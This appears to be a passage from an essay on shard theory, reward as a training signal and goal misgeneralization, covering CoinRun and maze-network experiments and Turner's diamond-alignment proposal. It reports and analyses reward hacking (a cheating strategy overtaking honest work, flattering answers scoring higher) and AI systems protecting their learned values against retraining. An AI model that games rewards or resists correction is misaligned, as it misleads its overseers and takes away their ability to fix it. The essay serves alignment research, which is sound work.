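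In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds but chooses his windows by whether they have one pane or two. He knows that a visible coating on the glass matters much more, but doesn't use this knowledge to frame the choice. To illustrate the effect on a learner with invented numbers, suppose that 90 percent of coated windows and 30 percent of uncoated ones go a year without killing a bird, and that 50 percent of double-pane windows and 40 percent of single-pane ones have the coating. A learner that receives a reward of 1 for each harmless window and sorts windows by panes will learn to value double panes at 0.60 and single panes at 0.54. A learner that sorts them by coating will learn to value coated windows at 0.90 and uncoated ones at 0.30. The same windows and rewards therefore produce a slight preference about panes in the first learner and a strong preference about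 coatings in the second.

A state space often shows which distinctions matter to someone without showing which side they favour. Someone who wanted to kill birds would sort windows by coating, just as someone who wanted to protect them would, and Aronowitz notes that many different rewards can make the same state space the best one. A con artist who studies a lonely widower's hopes may draw finer distinctions about them than the widower's children do. Paying careful attention to something may be part of caring about it, but caring also requires something that influences decisions in its favour. Aronowitz restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power, and knows of no experiment that has tested whether people's past values persist in how they divide up their options.

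Shard theory can accommodate much of this. Masha's habit of asking "meat or dairy?" becomes active in certain contexts and influences her decisions, so it is a value in Pope and Turner's broad sense. It is also a shard if past rewards produced it. Her concept of dairy is neither, since many people have that concept and never plan a meal around it.

Aronowitz's case of Zaid is harder for the theory. Zaid doesn't care about birds at first, but he picks up bird-related distinctions by making plans with his brother, who knows a lot about birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she is unsure whether others will share the intuition. Zaid may have learned these distinctions partly by predicting what his brother would say. If so, predictive learning has influenced his decisions without help from reward.

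### What the case against a goal slot needs

One can argue against the goal slot without claiming that reward builds the world model. Even if predictive learning builds every concept, a learner whose reward system is active from the start will have shards by the time its world model is any good, so it never understands the world while wanting nothing. This argument works only where predictive learning and reinforcement overlap in time. They do in human infants, but the mice that explored unrewarded corridors for ten days show that a brain can learn about something well before reward makes it matter, and developers of language models do most of the predictive training first. When children acquire moral concepts and moral motivation is a separate empirical question.

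The claim that values depend on concepts has better support, but it doesn't rule out a goal slot either. In the formula for the three-part agent, $U(s)$ assigns a number to each outcome $s$ that the world model can represent, so an objective in a slot would depend on the agent's concepts too. The dependence also runs in only one direction, because a mind can know about things that play no part in what it wants. For example, an animal can learn the layout of an empty maze without wanting anything in it. To argue against the slot, shard theory therefore also needs the structural claim that reinforcement changes many of the computations that make decisions, rather than installing an objective in one replaceable part.

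## The argument that no separate objective is waiting to be filled

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the main basis for the claim that reinforcement acts on many decision-making computations and never writes an objective into one replaceable part. Turner thinks the word "reward" encourages people to treat the signal as the learner's aim, because a reward sounds like something anyone would want. Turner proposes "cognition-updater" instead, since the signal only changes the learner's cognition.

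The argument against a goal slot has five steps. Turner's essay supplies the first three, and the theory of shards adds the other two.

1. Reward changes a learner by strengthening or weakening the computations that led up to it.
2. Those computations involve concepts that the learner was already using when it made its decision.
3. The learner's own reward is normally not one of those concepts.
4. So many separate strengthenings settle what the learner comes to care about, and each favours whatever concepts were in use at the time.
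5. None of them installs an objective, and no part of the learner stays empty until one does.

### Pizza, and a thought that gets no credit

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The reward from the first bite strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the expectation that the evening will be fun, the memory that the shop is close by, and the rule to bite when a slice is near the mouth. As with the baby and the juice, none of these thoughts is about reward, so the person gets better at going out for pizza without coming to want reward itself.

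Reinforcement would also strengthen any thought a person had about their reward circuitry at the time, but Turner adds that the credit would be split between that thought and thoughts about the shop and the friends.

Turner uses *reward optimizer* to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the pizza case, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. Oddly, Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. Turner concludes there that experience motivates people weakly, and doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.

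The baby sitting between a juice pouch and a friendly adult can show why an absent thought gets no credit. Its bid for the juice was 2.0. Suppose that two inputs make up this bid:

$$b_{\text{juice}} = w_{J}\,x_{J} + w_{R}\,x_{R}.$$

Here $x_J$ is 1 when the baby sees a pouch, and $x_R$ is 1 when it represents the reward it expects. Otherwise each is 0. The weights start at $w_J = 2.0$ and $w_R = 0$. After the baby reaches for the juice and receives a reward $R$ of 1, REINFORCE with a step size of 0.5 changes each weight by

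$$\Delta w_i = 0.5 \times R \times (1-p) \times x_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability of that reach, 0.73. A baby with no concept of its own reward has $x_R = 0$, so $w_J$ rises by about 0.13 and $w_R$ doesn't change. A thousand more sips would leave $w_R$ at zero.

Now suppose the baby does represent its expected reward, so that $x_R = 1$. Both weights rise by 0.13, even though $w_R$ was zero and the thought of reward therefore played no part in the choice. Under this rule, an input gets credit merely for being active. The third step of the argument therefore requires more than the pizza story suggests. No representation of reward can be active where the decision-making weights can pick it up, which is a stronger condition than the learner not having acted for the sake of reward.

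### Which learners the argument covers

Turner has narrowed the essay's claims twice. In a November 2022 correction, he withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and said instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In a September 2023 note, he restricted the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it receives, without searching through predicted outcomes.

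Other designs do aim at reward. AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody could build in full, by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that it would pursue reward no matter the consequences, but replies that no real training process has AIXI as its limit. Like the chess program with its scoring function, AIXI has an objective that someone wrote in.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the second step, that reward strengthens concepts already in use. He argued that a network starts out as random noise, so if training could only strengthen the thoughts a system already has, a language model could never have begun to think about the meanings of words. Turner conceded that training also creates new computations, but argued that it creates the ones the network needs to make its decisions. A network that learns to move right when there is an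 exit on the right, but not when there is a wall, has to distinguish exits from walls. It doesn't similarly need to represent the memory location that holds its reward. With this change the step holds, provided that representing reward wouldn't help the network choose better.

### Selection for high reward

Training keeps whatever earns reward, so one might expect it to produce systems that want reward. Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), a summary and critique from outside the project, makes a careful case for this. In a single task, many things always accompany reward. If a robot gets reward only when a letter arrives in the mail-room tray, caring about trays earns it as much as caring about reward. But if the robot also has a hundred other jobs, trays predict reward in only one of them. A system that pursues an imperfect stand-in for reward loses reward somewhere, and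 training works against the stand-in there. A system that directly optimises a representation of reward doesn't lose reward in this way.

Turner first replies that if selection for something made creatures aim at it, animals would aim at inclusive fitness, which natural selection favoured, but they do not. Turner adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always comes with it. If a learner gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. Turner also asks why an early learner would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls.

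That last reply works for one room, but if training moves through many rooms, the wall colour changes while the reward continues. The baby's two-weight example can be extended to a learner with ten tasks, a separate concept for each, and an expected-reward input that is active in all of them. If every weight starts at zero and an update in one task moves that task's concept weight and $w_R$ by the same amount, $w_R$ always equals the sum of the ten concept weights, which is ten times their average. Turner allows for this possibility, noting that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks while reinforcing each task-specific skill only narrowly.

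*Physics of RL* (2026) develops this more fully with a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about how the grader will score it or doesn't, and practice in one environment carries over to others. Such reasoning can take over even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody had tested the model against a real training run when it appeared.

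Turner's other reply concerns exploration. Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. One of them, *value iteration*, keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 100 ten steps away adds about 35 to the value of the starting point, enough to outweigh a reward of 20 close by. If people learned like this, Turner remarks, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The theorems assume that the learner keeps trying every action, which no real agent could do, since some actions would kill it.

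In the discussion under Chan's post, Turner gave a hypothetical case about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, in which a glitch gave a million points for a sequence of 300 exact actions. Even if the program had a 50% chance of making each correct move, it would perform the whole sequence about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. Training updates a system only on what it did, so the glitch would never affect it.

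Christiano thought this reply missed the point. Failure to explore keeps a learner from seeking reward only if reward and the intended task match almost perfectly in everything the learner ordinarily does, and they rarely match that well. When people grade answers, for instance, a slightly flattering answer may score slightly better, and a system can discover that without any rare sequence of actions.

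Steven Byrnes made a different objection to Chan, saying that programmers who dislike reward-seeking will redesign the training until it stops. Chan answered that if programmers halt a run when some second measure looks good, they are in effect selecting for the sum of both measures. Turner disagreed because halting a run does not update the network. Choosing the best of twelve finished runs supplies at most $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6, bits of selection, far less than training itself supplies.

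Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) helps show where the disagreement lies. In its simplest model, a system chooses among a few strategies, and training changes each strategy's score in proportion to how often the system uses it and how far its reward exceeds the current average. Geodesic compares an honest strategy that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks with a cheating strategy that always gets the reward.

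Suppose the system is honest 60 percent of the time, cheats 1 percent of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.49$. The push behind honesty is $0.6 \times (0.8 - 0.49)$, or about 0.19, and the push behind cheating is $0.01 \times (1 - 0.49)$, or about 0.005. Honesty grows about 36 times as fast, although cheating earns a higher reward. Later, when the system is honest 99 percent of the time and cheats the remaining 1 percent, the average is 0.802. An honest attempt then scores slightly below average, so the push behind honesty turns negative and cheating gains at its expense.

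If both strategies earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common. The model supports Turner when wanting the task and wanting the reward earn the same, and it supports Chan and Christiano when wanting the reward earns even slightly more and training lasts long enough. When updates come from small samples, chance in the first few steps can also lead identical systems to different strategies. Geodesic offers the model as an aid to intuition and says it doesn't prove that large networks behave the same way.

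The two sides' forecasts differ less than their slogans do. Turner put the chance that trained agents end up deciding primarily on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, at roughly 2 to 5 percent, and the chance that they care about it at least somewhat at about 60 percent. Chan thought that reward-seeking was quite likely by default but far from inevitable. Chan also borrows a comparison from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in which treating reward as the target is like Newton's mechanics, which isn't exactly true but is good enough for most purposes, and viewing reward as a chisel is like general relativity.

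The premise that reward is absent from the learner's thoughts is especially doubtful for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before any reinforcement begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) directly tests whether reward-seeking grew over the reinforcement training of OpenAI's o3 model.

### A simple algorithm that trains a planner

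The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's claim fails even for the simple methods it still covers, because such a method can train a system that itself pursues reward.

A small network without memory is trained with REINFORCE on a machine with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. It learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and secretly moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. It fits Turner's description exactly, because the reward strengthened its habit of pulling left without becoming something it aimed at.

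Suppose a network has a memory and receives its recent payoffs as an input, and the levers are swapped many times during training. After training, with its weights fixed, the network still adapts to a swap: it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing, and changes to the other one. Training has produced a second learning process within the network. The network behaves as if it estimated the probability of a swap and chose the lever with the higher expected payoff.

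Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good lever gives a reward half the time, the bad one never does, and the chance of a recent swap is 3 percent. Each failure doubles the odds that a swap has happened, because a failure is certain after a swap and only half likely otherwise. After five failures in a row the odds are $\frac{0.03}{0.97} \times 2^5 \approx 0.99$, or about even, and a sixth failure makes it clearly better to change levers.

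The learner in this example represents reward because the designers gave it reward as an input and made that input useful. Turner's claim still stands for learners where neither is true. One could also reply that the network has learned to pursue a payoff within its task, and may not pursue the number sent to the training code at all. The two are the same quantity in the lever game, so the experiment can't separate them. Even so, the fact that a training method doesn't plan for reward doesn't show that the trained system won't.

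### What remains if the learner does pursue reward

Even if Chan, Christiano and Gwern are right and some trained system ends up wanting reward above everything else, it would not have started with an empty slot for an objective. It would have formed a concept of reward, and reinforcement would have tied its decisions to that concept, much as the baby's decisions became tied to juice. So the premise that reward is normally absent from the learner's thoughts matters for what the learner comes to value, but much less for whether it ever had an empty slot.

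The argument supports the fairly narrow conclusion that anyone who wants to add an objective to a learner that reward has shaped from early on has to displace its existing shards or work through them. This describes how learning proceeds but implies little about where it ends. Many small updates can build a specialised part that no single update contained, as when image-recognition networks develop edge detectors. A search procedure with its own stored objective could in principle develop in the same way, with training building the slot for the objective and filling it at the same time.

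### Agentic shards

Shard theory itself includes a mechanism that might produce a single objective. Chan attributes nine theses to the theory, one of which is that "agentic shards will seize power". An *agentic shard* pursues a specific goal strategically in every context, while a simpler shard does little more than react. In Chan's example, a shard for being healthy steers a person away from the sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never becomes active and reward never strengthens it. Reward continues to strengthen the health shard.

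Chan illustrates the effect with the softmax rule. If the two shards both bid 1.0, each wins half the time. If the health shard's bid rises to 3.0 and the other stays at 1.0, the sweets shard wins about 12 percent of the time, and if the health shard's bid reaches 5.0, the sweets shard wins less than 2 percent. This is compatible with the shopper's craving being as strong as ever after a year away from the aisle, because only the opposing bid has changed. In many artificial networks, training also shrinks unused weights, which would gradually weaken the unused shard.

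Chan agreed that a system's agency should increase as it becomes more coherent, but was unsure whether this would look like a power grab or like shards merging and resolving their conflicts. A power grab would leave the system with something like the aim of one early shard, while a merger would leave it with a blend. In either case, the mature system might behave as though it had one stable objective. Shard theory would then explain where that objective came from, but would not have shown that it doesn't exist.

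### Who assumed a goal slot

Few people seem to claim outright that trained networks have goal slots. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith cites an analysis in which Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, writes as though they do. Carlsmith considers the question wide open. He distinguishes *clean* goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from the machinery for pursuing it, from a *messy* kind built out of locally triggered heuristics, impulses and desires. People seem to lie somewhere between. Someone can hear a description of an unfamiliar task and do it decently on the first attempt, which suggests general machinery that many goals can use. The same person may also reach into the cookie jar on impulse, without having decided to.

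Carlsmith illustrates the mess with two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because horror distracts him and he handles the animals too gently. If his skills were separate from his goals, he would do the job as well as Fred.

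Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot because it would be inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully general engine has to keep information its current goal doesn't need, in case another goal does. A specialised network can discard that information. This is a good reason to doubt that goals are completely separate from the rest of the network, but it is weaker evidence against a partial separation. Developers want systems that can do almost any task, and Carlsmith thinks this demand favours general reasoning about means and ends.

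Belrose and Pope also doubt that a stored objective would determine what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the language model proposes vastly more plans, the winner might have the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. The part that looks like a goal slot contains "avoid lawsuits", but the planner as a whole would choose whatever odd plan the second network scores best. It wouldn't hack a server or blackmail anyone to avoid a lawsuit.

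Nate Soares long described the main difficulty of alignment as pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. He has since explained that he did not mean that a practical AI would come with a goal slot and that the hard part would be getting the right goal into it. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of badly connected parts with no distinct goal, whose behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. In his view, engineers would have to learn to build a goal slot, or anything close to one, and are unlikely to manage it unless they choose methods that make a mind easier to understand and aim. Soares says that the old puzzle of designing a machine that does nothing but make diamonds was meant to draw attention to this difficulty, so a training scheme that makes a system care about diamonds a little, in some contexts, doesn't solve it.

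Soares and the shard theorists therefore agree about the early stages but disagree about how reassuring they are. Soares thinks that a mind far more capable than humans will have resolved its internal conflicts and will act as if it had one goal, which it may even hold in a separate component. But he expects that by then it won't let anyone change what that component contains.

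## Knowing without caring: values bound to proxy concepts

If Soares is right that a capable mind will protect whatever goals it ends up with, it matters a lot which concepts its shards formed around before it became that capable. Knowing about something means having an accurate concept of it. In shard theory's terms, caring about it means having a shard that uses the concept to favour plans that bring it about. The con artist has an accurate concept of the widower's hopes, but the shards that bid for the con artist's plans are about money, so the hopes would stop influencing those plans if the widower were poor.

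A learner can know about something without caring about it if predictive learning supplies the concept but reinforcement never strengthens a decision that used it. Someone raised in a cricket-loving family may know the rules perfectly and not care who wins. It can also happen when reward arrives while the right concept is active, but a proxy concept is active too and gains more influence. The second case is harder to notice because the learner behaves throughout training just as it would if it cared about the right thing.

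### Two concepts that always coincide

Suppose a character in a video game gets a reward for touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The character's bid for running to the end has two inputs, "coin" with a starting weight of 0.2 and "right" with a starting weight of 1.0. The coin's weight might be lower because a coin takes up only a few pixels and is harder to detect.

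The total bid is 1.2. If standing still has a bid of 0, the character runs to the end with probability 0.77 under the softmax rule. Both inputs were active, so after a success, REINFORCE with a step size of 0.5 raises each weight by $0.5 \times (1-0.77)$, or about 0.12. Every later success also raises both weights equally. By the time the total bid reaches 6.0, the weights are 2.6 and 3.4, and the character runs to the end more than 99 percent of the time.

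Now someone puts the coin on the left. The coin input bids 2.6 for going left and the position input bids 3.4 for going right, so the character goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69, the same as before training. Training has made the character much better at getting coins, but it hasn't changed its preference between coins and the right-hand side, because the gap between the bids has stayed at 0.8.

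A few training levels with the coin on the left would change this. When the character happens to go left and gets the coin, the update raises the weight on the coin and lowers the weight on going right.

| Stage | "Coin" weight | "Right" weight | Chance of going right when they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| After training on levels where they coincide | 2.60 | 3.40 | 0.69 |
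| After one success on a separating level | 2.95 | 3.05 | 0.53 |
| After two successes | 3.21 | 2.79 | 0.40 |

The character would need about five separating levels, on average, to get those two successes. If it always followed the higher bid, it would never reach the coin on the left and would learn nothing under this rule.

The equal updates are a simplification. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a similar model to real agents and let some features learn faster than others. If all features learn at the same speed, their formula for the weights after long training reduces to

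$$w = w_0 + \frac{V - \phi\cdot w_0}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w_0$ holds the starting weights, $\phi$ marks which features the goal has, and $V$ is the total bid at which learning levels off. With $V = 6$ and both features present, each weight rises by $(6-1.2)/2 = 2.4$, as in the table. If the position weight moved four times as fast as the coin weight, the weights would end at 1.16 and 4.84, and the character would go right about 98 percent of the time.

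Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, and often retrained them on a second object. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes it had not seen in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After retraining, agents were still somewhat attracted to the features of their first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The formula explains this, because a new feature gains little value when the old one already supplies most of $V$.

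### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the coin experiment with real agents in CoinRun, a platform game. The character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

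An agent that only runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough to make the agent go to coins anywhere.

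Cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal can be too rare to help, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and separating levels make up 1 percent of training. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. They trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 percent to correct the proxy in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third.

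It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young usually found. In a third game, the only reward came from opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept pursuing them after it had enough, collecting all of them before opening the last chest although half were useless.

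The same rewards can even produce different proxies in two networks that train together. The coin agents had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated the reward to come and helped to train the actor. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's proxy was a direction, while the critic's was apparently a place. This mismatch isn't evidence about whether the actor contains a goal slot, because the critic doesn't choose moves.

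However, the coin agent probably doesn't know about the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained two controllers to decide when a coin agent should get help from an expert. One controller saw the game's image and called for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal features and called for help 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues inferred that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin.

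Shard theory can explain this. The agent learned only from reward, and on its training levels it earned no extra reward for telling the coin from the end of the level. A learner that also had to predict the next image would have needed to represent the coin. But if this explanation is right, CoinRun is a poor example of knowing without caring, because the agent may not have had a concept of the coin to care about.

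### The maze network

A better example is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised, then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, forcing it to choose. In many of the remaining mazes, it went toward the corner.

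Three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. The distances were the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. A planner seeking cheese should count steps and ignore how close the cheese is through a wall, whereas a shard might well become more active when the cheese looks near. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is therefore evidence for a shard, but fairly weak evidence. When the researchers repeated the analysis on thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, the effect was zero or reversed in four.

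To find out whether the network represented the cheese, the researchers moved the cheese around and looked at the activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven channels, the high values moved with the cheese. The researchers then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

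The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to 5.5. The mouse often walked to the part of the maze matching that activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked worst for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

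In another test, they recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference, a "cheese vector", from the activations while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there. Making both changes together produced both effects, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate.

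Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so it may have changed what the network perceived without changing its attraction to cheese. The single-activation edit is ambiguous in the same way, since it seems to make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. The strongest evidence for a gap between knowing and caring is that the network often goes to the corner even though it has channels that track the cheese's location.

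### Training an AI to care about diamonds

If separating cases can tie decisions to the right concept, one might use them deliberately. Turner set out such a plan in October 2022, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The aim is an AI that cares about diamonds, which are much simpler than human values. In Turner's story the AI eventually kills everyone, and the plan still succeeds, because the only test is whether the AI ends up making lots of diamonds. The training has four main parts:

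1. The AI learns by prediction from a very large amount of data, with extra material about diamonds, so that it has the concept before any reward arrives. It also learns to move by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. They could even inspect its internal features and choose cases that only the diamond feature separates correctly.
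3. It then moves on to harder tasks, such as chess and real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each.
4. Trainers offer it gambles. It receives a penalty for taking two certain diamonds and a reward for taking a 50 percent chance of five, so it learns to prefer more diamonds on average.

Turner places the second part early, while the AI still acts almost by reflex and doesn't know that it is in training. The timing matters because an AI that already had other aims and understood the process could avoid sapphires just to keep its aims from changing. Once the AI does understand its training, Turner expects it to protect the value that training gave it by rejecting any change that would lead to fewer diamonds. He considers a pure diamond maximiser extremely hard to produce, and expects the finished AI to also have weaker shards for power, games, reward and human approval.

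Turner also argues that once a diamond shard earns the reward, further training does little to strengthen rival concepts. Brown and Young's results support this for small networks. A commenter on the proposal doubted that it holds for very large networks, where each update is small and may strengthen every feature that would have helped, as happened with "coin" and "right".

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares first objected that this training produces an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. He argued that to make it think, the trainers must use tasks that require thinking, and the rewards will then promote goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the curriculum already contains hard tasks, and agreed that the AI would develop other shards.

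The example of ten tasks and a weight for expected reward shows why this exchange doesn't settle much. A concept that is active in every task receives credit from all of them. The diamond concept receives credit this way because each task ends with a diamond, which supports Turner. But a general drive to gain information or keep options open is also useful in nearly every task, so it would receive credit in the same way, which supports Soares.

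Soares also objects that even if training produced a diamond shard, the AI would acquire many related attractions, such as to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style, or to being near a diamond rather than to diamonds existing. The trainers' contrast cases, the sapphire and the shiny object, would help with glitter, but they don't separate being near diamonds from diamonds existing, because the trainers give the reward when the AI is close to a diamond. Turner accepts that the AI would acquire some of these attractions but asks why they should replace the diamond shard and not merely accompany it. He agrees that failing to form the shard properly is a main way the plan could fail, and regards how to form it as a research question.

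The deepest disagreement is about what happens when the AI reflects on its own conflicting shards. Soares argued that the strongest impulse need not win. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and the strength of the enjoyment doesn't show which feeling would survive long reflection. Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would bid against any resolution that predictably led to fewer diamonds. One commenter expected the shards most involved in planning, such as those for science or power, to have the advantage. Another thought trainers could treat reflection as one more context and reward the AI for reaching the right conclusion there. The experiments on maze agents don't bear on this because those agents don't reflect.

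Udell's *Shard Theory* gives an optimistic version of the same picture. A learner in a complicated world picks up every proxy that earns extra reward, so it isn't hard to get it to pick up the intended concept too. Udell thinks that if a small part of a powerful AI's values were human ones, those shards would bargain for a share of the future, and even a small share would be very valuable. Soares doubts that the part of those values that survives reflection would still be about the intended thing.

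### How a goal slot would fail instead

An AI with a goal slot could also know what people want without caring about it, if the slot kept a crude early objective or training had filled it with "get to the right-hand side". Shard theory and the goal-slot account differ on when this failure arises, how complete it is and how one might repair it.

On shard theory's account, there is no single moment when the objective goes in, which is the important moment on the slot account. Brown and Young's retrained agents provide a rough test. After the second stage of training, the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, which should have left no trace if that stage had simply overwritten a slot. A version of the model based only on the last goal also predicted the agents' choices less well. The exact order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored order did nearly as well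 as the full model.

A slot that holds one proxy should produce the same choice whenever the proxy and the intended goal lead to different choices, whereas shards should produce a mixture that varies with the situation, as the maze network's choices did. But the slot might hold a weighted sum, with some points for cheese and some for the corner, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. In 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, Brown and Young found that a single fixed score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. This is roughly what a utility function would produce. However, all their tests put two objects in the same kind of maze, so the context hardly varied.

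The accounts differ most on how an agent's goals could be repaired. If the agent kept its objective in a slot, engineers could find the slot and overwrite it. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* points out that they would need to know both which goal they want and which encoding inside the agent corresponds to it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes searching for such an encoding with simple classifiers that try to read the current goal from the agent's activations. The maze network is a partial success, because changing one number was enough to redirect the mouse. But the edit changed where the network represented the cheese as being, while a real slot would let someone replace cheese with a different goal.

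Shard theory suggests repairing the system with more reinforcement on cases that separate the intended concept from its proxies. In the coin example, training on levels with a coin but no right-hand side to run to would raise the coin weight from 2.6 to 6 and leave the pull to the right at 3.4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a training method that finds suitable cases automatically by favouring levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which are often the ones where it follows a proxy. In one maze game, this method corrected agents when only 1 percent of levels separated the concept from its proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10 percent. The method still needs such levels to exist and the reward to be correct on them.

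On both accounts, a value bound to a proxy may have to be corrected early. Turner's diamond story relies on the AI learning to protect its diamond shard from further training, and an AI whose strongest shard had formed around a proxy would have the same reason to protect that shard.

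## The pointers problem and whether reinforcement dissolves it

Whether an AI learns a shard for diamonds or for something slightly different, that shard can only be about a concept in the AI's own world model. Human values have the same limitation, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth described the difficulty it causes in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Someone who cares about a friend's happiness never observes it directly, but uses their world model to infer it from the friend's face and voice. The *pointers problem* is how to make a system's values refer to the real things people care about, when people can grasp those things only through concepts in their own world models.

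Statisticians call inferred quantities *latent variables*. Wentworth modeled a person as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and observed that nearly everything in its utility function is latent. People value trees and other people, not the light that reaches their eyes, and they want their friends to be happy, not merely to look happy. But "happy friend" is a variable in somebody's model, and such a variable may not match anything real, as when someone sincerely values the happiness of ghosts.

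People can also value things they will never find out about. Wentworth's examples include the fate of someone who went missing ten years ago and the happiness of strangers one will never affect. No choice a person makes depends on those strangers, so we couldn't tell that the person cares about them even from a perfect record of their behaviour.

### Learning from pictures

In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what a person values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country.

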